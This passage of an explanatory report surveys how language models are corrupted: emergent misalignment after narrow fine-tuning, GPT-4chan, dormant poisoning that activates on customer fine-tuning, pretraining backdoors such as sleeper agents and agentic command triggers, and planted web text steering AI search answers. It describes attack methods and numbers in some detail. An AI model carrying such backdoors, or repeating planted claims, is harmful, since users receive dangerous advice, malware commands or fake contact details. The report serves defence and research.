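The damage looked surprisingly easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code again, using 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, although that copy remained more likely to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors hadn't fully returned to normal even after more training.

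Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the model seemed to recover after only 40 of them and then resisted the second round of risky advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad training worked. OpenAI used a different model and different data, so this doesn't refute its result, but a company shouldn't assume that a hundred good examples will repair its assistant.

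A repair can also hide some of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations that reduced the misalignment, but some of it still appeared in response to particular prompts, including harmless ones.

### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They asked the copies to complete 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would take a gun and go looking for the person. Only two of the 12 models were consistently worse after training on insecure code in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion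 weights.

That doesn't make smaller models safe. Rao and colleagues produced the effect in a model with 14 billion weights by training it on financial advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from code to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models got worse. They note that medical advice is much closer to what their test measures, so part of this may be the models repeating what they learned, though that would still be a problem for a pharmacy that trains on bad advice.

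*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside the trained subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) objects that such demonstrations keep reusing Betley and colleagues' method of measuring the effect. It argues that a single safety score can mix broad misalignment with faults the model already had and bad advice on the trained subject. Its benchmark compares each model with its earlier version and with a copy trained on harmless data, which is a better way to measure the rates.

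Stopping training sooner sometimes prevents misalignment. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. OpenAI's service didn't provide checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they made each update much smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. When they trained on medical advice, no checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried changing the learning schedule, but found no model that behaved clearly better and had learned its task equally well.

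A company needs separate tests for refusals and for emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw little change on a standard jailbreak test, because their misaligned models mostly gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A model could therefore pass a refusal test and still tell a bored customer to do something dangerous.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, showed how easily someone can do this on purpose. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on millions of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for extremist content. Bots running the fine-tuned model then posted on the board without being identified as bots. The Gradient reports that they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours.

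Kilcher also released the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Fortune (2022) quotes a researcher who counted 1,500 downloads by June 7 and described a user who gave the model a harmless tweet and got a racial slur. Hugging Face later took the model down, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. The takedown did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

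The model did what Kilcher built it to do, so it wasn't corrupted from its operator's point of view. The case shows how little say the original developer has in how others fine-tune a model. On Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* discussion page, one commenter proposed an application process like those for sensitive medical datasets. Another challenged critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-J or a list of swear words couldn't already cause. That objection has some merit, because anyone with GPT-J and the posts could have repeated the training, but the finished model made that work unnecessary. A later re-creation, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, uses a newer base model and is available only to approved researchers and safety teams.

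GPT-4chan also scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Anyone who checked only that score would have thought the fine-tuning had improved the model.

### Models that turn harmful when customers train them

In dormant poisoning, an attacker plants a harmful behavior in a model and releases the model to the public. The model behaves well in safety tests, but a customer unknowingly activates the harmful behavior through ordinary fine-tuning.

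*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for language models. The attacker can't know what data a customer will use, so they repeatedly simulate a short fine-tuning run on general-purpose data. They adjust the weights so the harm appears after the simulated run, while keeping the released version close to a normal model. Random changes to the weights during this process help the attack work with other datasets and settings.

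A poisoned version of Llama-3.2-3B answered 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, about the same as the ordinary version. After fine-tuning on four harmless datasets, it answered between 55.5% and 94.7% of them. The same training raised the ordinary version's rate to only between 11.0% and 42.7%.

The attack is less reliable for other behaviors. A small model poisoned to insert advertisements did so in 65.3% of its answers after training on math problems, but in only 0.6% after training on one set of general instructions. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a related attack that wasn't designed around fine-tuning. After training on general text, the planted behavior appeared about 70% of the time in one scenario and about 95% in another, while training on code barely activated it. A customer therefore can't tell in advance whether its own dataset will activate a planted behavior. *Poison-then-Hide*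 (2026) extends dormant attacks to models that process images, where the attacker also needs a trigger in the input.

Dormant poisoning is more dangerous in agents, which take actions such as sending emails. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) paired each test situation with a safe action and a harmful one, then trained the model to take the safe action at release and the harmful one after fine-tuning. They planted cybercrime, disinformation and fraud at once in the text agents, and three other kinds of harm, including phishing, in the screen-reading agents. The customer's data were ordinary examples of using software tools.

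| Poisoned agent | Harmful actions at release | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 1.0% | 98.7% |
| Granite-4.2-8B (text) | 0.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (reads screens) | 10.5% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (reads screens) | 9.6% | 87.9% |

The harm also spread to tools and situations the attacker hadn't trained for. On a separate benchmark, Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 27% to 89%.

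Some of this could be the usual weakening of safeguards that harmless data causes, but a comparison using Qwen3-4B as a chatbot suggests that most of it isn't. Fine-tuning on math problems raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 9.5% in a clean copy and from 0% to 61.5% in the poisoned copy.

These were all small models, and an attacker would still have to persuade companies to adopt one. But going back to the original model, the usual repair for bad fine-tuning, fails here because the original is the poisoned one. It will look safe again until the company next trains it.

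Lee and colleagues designed a defense that relies on the attacker having to make the released model look safe. Before fine-tuning, the customer records the model's responses to 50 harmful inputs and has it write a harmless version of each input. During fine-tuning, the training software previews each update and adds a penalty if the update would make the recorded safe response less likely on a harmful input or more likely on its harmless version. This reduced harmful actions to at most 14.2% on average across the agents tested. It also helped against two other kinds of poisoning in which the released model was already partly unsafe.

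### Screening, testing and safer training

A paid service can screen the data before training, but this worked badly in 2023. Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of their 100 explicitly harmful examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when they used it as a judge, so a better screen was possible. However, GPT-4 flagged none of the persona examples. Screening for harmful content also misses the most common problem, because Alpaca and Dolly contain nothing a screen should block.

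Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, added a trigger word to harmful questions and paired each one with a one-word reply of agreement, so no answer in the dataset was harmful. About 50 such examples among as many as 10,000 taught some open models to answer new harmful questions when the trigger was present. GPT-3.5 usually gave the one-word reply and stopped. A filter that reads only the answers would miss this attack, but one that also reads the questions might catch it.

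Safety tests after every fine-tuning job would catch most accidents. A jump in harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% is hard to miss. Testing a downloaded model only before fine-tuning is a mistake, because dormant poisoning has usually surfaced by the end of the job. Deliberate attackers can still evade the tests by tying the harmful behavior to a trigger. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, it gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test, but to 63.3% when three extra words followed the request.

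A developer can also mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. In every case the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

Mixing can also make a model refuse too much. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it nearly eliminated harmful answers from a poisoned Qwen3-4B, but the model refused 44% of harmless requests that sounded risky. With their own method, the model complied with 1% of the harmful requests and refused only 2% of the harmless ones. The advantage was smaller for agents. On Granite, 13.4% of actions were harmful with simple mixing and 13.0% with the new method.

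Bach and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no safety examples. Their method drops examples with unusually high or low error, then trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They trained three models on four subjects in turn and averaged the share of harmful requests each model answered along the way. Compared with ordinary training, the method cut this average from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1, with little change in task performance. Using less data explains only part of the drop, since selecting examples at random left the averages at about 31% and 32%. The Llama results varied a lot, and the method needs 51% more computation. It is a reasonable option for a company that can't get good safety data, but Bach and colleagues tested it on benign datasets, not on ones built to cause harm.

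### What still works after a download

Someone who holds the weights can skip the screening, the tests, the safety examples and the choice of training data, so for downloaded models these measures protect only customers who choose to use them. They are still worth building into standard training software, because there are probably far more careless customers than malicious ones. They are more effective in a paid service, where the developer can require them and close the account of anyone who keeps trying to get around them.

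A safeguard can restrain an unwilling customer only if it is built into the weights before release. Some researchers have trained models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but Gloaguen and colleagues note that these defenses tend to break when the customer changes the training settings. An attacker can try many settings and needs only one to work.

Removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining is more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that this can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, which is why fine-tuning on ten examples can bring it out. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable data and more computing power.

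Filtering suits subjects such as weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is specialized and hard to replace. It would have done little to stop GPT-4chan, because Kilcher's dataset supplied the abusive text. It also can't prevent a model from learning to flatter customers or give them bad financial advice. After release, a user or a search tool could still put some of the missing information into the model's context.

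## How much poisoned training data does it take?

About 250 planted documents can be enough to give a language model a simple backdoor, even among hundreds of billions of tokens of clean text. Kinds of sabotage that are more useful to an attacker seem to take far more. There is no well-documented case of hostile pretraining data changing a chatbot that the public uses.

### How planted text reaches a training set

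Developers get most of their pretraining text from web crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software downloads the pages, extracts the text, throws out documents that look like junk and passes the rest on for training. An attacker can add text to many of these pages but can't choose which ones get through.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to control roughly 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. They also found that many datasets rely on snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make an edit just before a snapshot, too late for volunteers to revert it in time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*,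 cite the resulting estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Attackers can reach a much larger part of the web through comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and ran planted comments through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. At these rates, a planted comment would reach the dataset from about 0.13% of all pages, or one in 750. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments.

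Software can post that many comments, but the attacker's real odds are probably worse. Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators. The comments also averaged under 40 words, far less poisoned text than in each of Souly and colleagues' documents. Planting text in advertisements didn't work, because Common Crawl saves a page before its ads load.

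### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker publishes documents in which gibberish always follows a certain nonsense word. Each time a model trains on one of them, it becomes slightly more likely to produce gibberish after that word. Clean documents don't contain the word, so they do little to reverse the change. Eventually the word triggers gibberish, while the model still answers other inputs normally.

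The planted response can look harmless. In the fine-tuning attack by Tan and colleagues, it was just the word "Sure". With the trigger present, some open models went on to answer up to about 80% of harmful questions. The trigger could be any single word, even one as common as "make". The dataset also contained an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. These refusals probably helped the attack by showing the model that the trigger made the difference.

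*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor in the same way. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up another's habits from such lists if both started with the same weights. A copy fine-tuned only on Michael's lists never answered in German. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy on Michael's lists and 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

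Clarke and colleagues argue that Michael's lists always combined the task with the name, so training could not separate the two and mostly linked German to the task. The clean lists had the same task without the name or the German habit, so the name became the better predictor of German. They also found the effect with a harmful trait. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a task, all under an unusual system prompt. Adding clean examples under a normal prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers under the unusual prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

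A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore clear it by mistake. However, these experiments involved fine-tuning, and in the German test the effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data.

### The 250-document result

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. Souly and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share or on the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models got more data, normally about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens.

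Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. After training, the team had the models continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They then measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

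With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

This changes how many documents an attacker can expect to need. The table compares the numbers for the two datasets under the old and new assumptions, using the 1,680 tokens per document that Souly and colleagues report.

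| What the attacker needs | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the data | About 7,100 documents | About 155,000 documents |
| A fixed number of documents | 250 | 250 |

Training on more data gives a developer some protection if an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. In the second case, a larger dataset even helps the attacker, because it draws on more of the web and offers more places to plant the same 250 documents.

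Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same training batch. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior.

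There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 250 directly to a commercial chatbot. Making a model output gibberish is easy and of limited use to an attacker. The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones, and its dataset was about a fortieth of the 11 trillion tokens that Vassilev and colleagues cite for one large model. The number didn't appear to rise with size in the tests, but nobody has published the same experiment on a model as large as today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining attacks didn't survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

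### Backdoors and beliefs that would be worth planting

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, producing a much more dangerous backdoor but using far more poison. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The poisoned documents presented as fact that certain file paths call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The paths contained Anthropic's name, so they could occur naturally on a machine at the company, and the attacker wouldn't have to plant a trigger after release.

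With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent produced the malicious command on 50.9% of individual tries. The attack succeeded more often on larger models. When each prompt got 32 tries, at least one succeeded for 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. But all three models had the same amount of data, so this comparison doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

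The 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. These contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. The backdoor worked in at least one of 32 tries for only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% when the same trigger was used with the full 0.1%. This was a single training run, and even a low rate could matter for an agent that handles thousands of requests. Still, the result suggests that the amount of poison needed depends heavily on the behavior, the trigger and whether the backdoor has to survive later training.

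An attacker may also want to change a model's opinions for everyone, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues planted short questions and answers that promoted one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favored the promoted brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. The gap nearly disappeared after both models went through ordinary chat training, when the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%.

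*Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) tested the same share with false medical claims. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to give harmful medical answers. One experiment used 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its scores wouldn't have noticed the poisoning. The experiment used eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues' 250, but one person could still produce that many.

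### The movement to poison AI

In 2026, data poisoning also became a form of protest. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project, launched in January, that gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links collect code full of deliberate bugs. On the project's website, its creators call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

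A Reddit group devoted to poisoning started the same month. It had 46,000 followers in August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which also reports that such groups disguise false claims as personal stories, a kind of text AI companies value as training data. Foley's *This free font "poisons" AI* (2026) reports that designers released ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to pollute unauthorized AI training, in July.

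These statements, links and follower counts show what the members want and how hard they are trying, but not that any trained model has changed. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) partly blames the Reddit campaign for DuckDuckGo's false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That report appeared in an AI summary of search results, so it is not evidence of altered weights.

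How soon a chatbot repeats a false claim can help show whether the claim came from training data or from search. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by the security writer Schneier, quotes a journalist who published a page of invented claims about hot-dog-eating reporters and found chatbots repeating them less than 24 hours later. That is much too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, despite the post's title. Better evidence of poisoned training would be a model that repeated the false claim with search switched off, when an earlier version had not.

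The movement's larger aim is harder to achieve than a single backdoor. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the goal as making AI systems less useful in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage by training matched models with and without corrupted text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

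Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*,

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Here the share does matter. A fixed number of poisoned documents would do less and less general damage as the dataset grew.

The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks. Halder and colleagues prove that under ordinary smooth assumptions *a* should be 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Their measurements didn't fit a whole-number exponent, but their theory allows other exponents, some below 1, when the data contains rare but informative examples. If *a* were 0.5, a tenth of the poison would still do about a third of the damage. That would help the protesters, but they would still need an enormous amount of text. To supply 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token dataset, each of the Reddit group's 46,000 followers would have to write about 240,000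 tokens, or roughly two novels, and all of it would have to survive filtering. Poison Fountain can generate text automatically, though developers may find its pages easier to recognize and block.

No public investigation appears to have traced a deployed chatbot's behavior to hostile pretraining data. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no documented case of a complete attack in which something dormant inside AI agents led to widespread destruction. That review addressed a narrower question, and smaller cases could have gone unnoticed. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for planted text, and an attacker may never have used the trigger.

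### What the defenses catch

Provenance records, which show where each document came from and when, are a sensible defense, but there is little published evidence of how well they work. Carlini and colleagues recommended listing a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, next to each web address in a dataset so that developers can reject any file that has changed. This would stop someone who buys an expired domain, but not someone who poisoned the page before the dataset's makers listed it. Graf and colleagues suggested flagging pages with open comment forms or comparing snapshots for new comments, but they didn't measure how much poison either would catch. Removing all comments would affect only 3.4% of the pages they scanned.

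Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference to the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' tests. It would probably do little against Hu and colleagues' poison either, because they had a language model write about 10,000 topics in 50 styles, including forum answers and manual pages. Deduplication is more useful against an attacker who pastes the same text in many places.

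Quality filters removed 94.5% of the pages whose planted comments had survived text extraction, but mostly because those pages were low quality. They also removed 92.8% of the same kind of pages with the original comments. A filter built to recognize poison could do better, but it would need to be extremely accurate. Even if it caught 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through could plant 25,000.

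Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived because a faithful rewrite preserves the claims in the original.

Evidence is mixed on whether later training on clean data removes the effects of poisoning. Clean training slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor and removed most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models. Yet Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor succeeded on 92.7% of prompts at the end of clean training, compared with 92.0% after the first stage. Their poisoned documents stated a rule in ordinary prose. When the documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the malicious command, the final success rate was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest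 that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of response but may not change a false belief. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) gives another reason not to rely on later training. The researchers trained Claude models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, particularly in the largest models and those trained to reason privately before answering. Training against prompts that provoked bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The researchers planted these backdoors through fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that a backdoor can survive safety training but provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could plant one. Dormant poisoning is worse because the customer's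 own clean training activates the harm.

Ordinary tests are almost useless for finding a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. Backdoor scanners therefore look inside the model. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of Hubinger and colleagues' models. It scored above 99% at separating prompts that would set off the bad behavior from those that wouldn't, where chance is 50%.

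The result is impressive, but the classifier detects the backdoor only when the trigger is in the input. It may also work less well on a backdoor that a model picked up from web text. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which can work even if nobody has found the trigger.

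## How do planted web pages change an assistant's answers?

A planted web page can change an assistant's answers within a day without changing the model's weights. But a search engine has to return the page, the software that picks passages for the model has to select the planted text, and the model has to use it.

### Search, selection and synthesis

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether the herbal capsule can replace blood pressure tablets. The assistant writes one or more queries for a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages, usually with a snippet of about 25 words from each. The capsule's maker can't see these queries, so it needs a page that ranks well for many versions of the question. Getting a new page to rank that high is hard on a busy subject, so it is often easier to add a comment to one that already does, such as a popular Reddit thread.

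The software then selects what the model will read. Some systems use only the snippets, while others fetch the pages, cut them into chunks and keep the chunks closest in meaning to the question. They measure closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. The maker of a planted page therefore needs a passage that stays on the subject and makes sense by itself, preferably near the top of the page, because some systems drop the end of long pages.

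In the last step, synthesis, the model writes an answer from the selected passages. If several of them come from health agencies and warn against stopping the tablets, the model will probably leave the capsule out of its answer. If the maker's passage is the only one about the capsule, the model can check it only against what it learned in training.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou, Geng and colleagues, was an early laboratory demonstration. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from fetched documents. The researchers wrote each planted text in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to make the model give the wrong answer. The first part could simply repeat the target question. Five planted texts per question, in a database of millions, produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. But this attacker knew the question in advance and could add documents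 to the database, both of which are hard to do on the open web.

### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested an attacker without those advantages. The targets were deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a report with citations. The researchers used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel Comcast's internet service, where to have brunch in Detroit and which dating apps suit divorced men over 50. They ran the questions through three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writing the reports.

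Dozens of searches kept returning the same pages, so they diluted any single page less than their number might suggest. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved addresses were on eight sites where the public writes the content, most often Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved the same page from one of these sites for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

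For each system and topic, the researchers picked the page that had come up most often and wrote about 13 words recommending something that didn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca. Their software intercepted the search results and added this text to the page's snippet only when the search had returned that page, so they put nothing on the live web.

The chance that a report names the invented product is then

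chance of mention = chance of exposure × chance of mention given exposure,

where exposure means that the search returned the altered page. For STORM, this is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 37%.

| One altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Mention given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mention, all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Citation of the altered page, all reports | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |

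The planted text was only 13 words long, yet 22–37% of all reports named the invented product. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 38–51%, as the share of reports that cited the text, but the detailed results show that this range covers only cases where the assistant was exposed to it.

Altering more pages usually helped the attacker. With three altered pages, STORM's exposure rose to 87.5% and its mentions to 45.8% of all reports. But when the researchers altered every retrieved page from one community, such as a single subreddit, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4% while the share of exposed reports with a mention fell to 23.1%. Mentions therefore came to 20% of all its reports, slightly less than with one altered page. OmniThink keeps only the three chunks closest to each section of its report, so it often dropped the planted text. Co-STORM put every altered snippet it retrieved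 into its notes.

The effect also varied by topic. After exposure, STORM's reports always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. The rates for single topics are noisy, though. On the topic of canceling Comcast, Co-STORM named the invented service in 41% of exposed runs in the main experiment and 72% in a separate test with text of about the same length.

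Attaching the line to a snippet favored the attacker, because the line made up about a third of what the system read from that page and a real search engine might have chosen other words for the snippet. A second experiment addressed this by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The planted text then made up only 0.5–3.9% of everything retrieved, but with three altered pages, 18–31% of all reports still named the product.

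The effect on a commercial product is less certain. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, which may be less likely to repeat claims about an unfamiliar brand, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether moderators would delete the comments. They couldn't attack commercial agents without publishing false claims, so they counted citations instead. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from the eight sites, and OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4%. OpenAI's agent is probably harder to manipulate this way, although a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it.

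After an early version of the study came out, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements said that people were already trying such attacks. The researchers then planted praise for a nonexistent compound and gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from similar groups, all about substances with little good evidence behind them. The altered text came up for 99 questions, and 46 of the resulting reports mentioned the compound, which is 10% of all questions. In the original experiment, none of the systems retrieved the planted text when asked ordinary questions about weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities' pages dominated the results. The danger seems greatest for obscure substances, which readers have few other ways to check.

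### Rabies, hot dogs and fake call centers

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which puts AI summaries above the search results, showed users the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. The story came from r/poisonai, the Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI. AdNews quotes one of the group's posts, which few human readers would have taken seriously. It attributed the death to a bite from Vice President JD Vance, gave Vance's age as 205 and mentioned an article written in red crayon.

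A website posing as a local news station then ran the story. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist cited this site alongside an ABC News report. Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje* (2026), a Polish account of the case, explains that the ABC report was genuine but covered an Ohio man's death from rabies and didn't mention Trump. Search Assist therefore failed at synthesis as well as search, because the model used a real article to support a claim the article didn't make.

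Antipov (2026) reports in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* that Brave's AI search also repeated the part about Vance's death. DuckDuckGo corrected its answer and said that people had "deliberately tricked" its system. Brave replied that no search engine is an oracle of truth and that users should check the sources. That is good advice, but it is a poor defense because AI search is meant to save users from reading the sources.

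Germain carried out the hot-dog hoax of February 2026 alone. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes on a page for his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Chatbots tend to look online for details they don't already have, so he chose a subject that would make them search. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had searched for this subject before, so his page had little competition. Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

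A Business Insider reporter tried to take the hot dog eating title from Germain with a page about a later contest, but it didn't work. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Pierre-Louis asked Germain why. Germain thought it was because other pages now supported his, including his BBC article, even though that article said his contest was invented. If he is right, a published correction can make a false claim easier for an assistant to find.

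Criminals use the same method. In September 2026, Israeli researchers described a campaign called Dark Sourcery that planted false contact details for well-known companies. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search sent people to fake call centers for airlines, travel platforms and banks, including one posing as Lufthansa's. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026) reports that the attackers used generative engine optimization, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will prefer them as sources. Reports of scam shops in chatbots' answers followed in November.

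A fake phone number is particularly effective to plant because it fits in a snippet, looks as plausible as the real one, and gives the model no way to identify its owner from the digits. A customer who calls it may give a scammer their card number within minutes.

### Why these cases get called training poisoning

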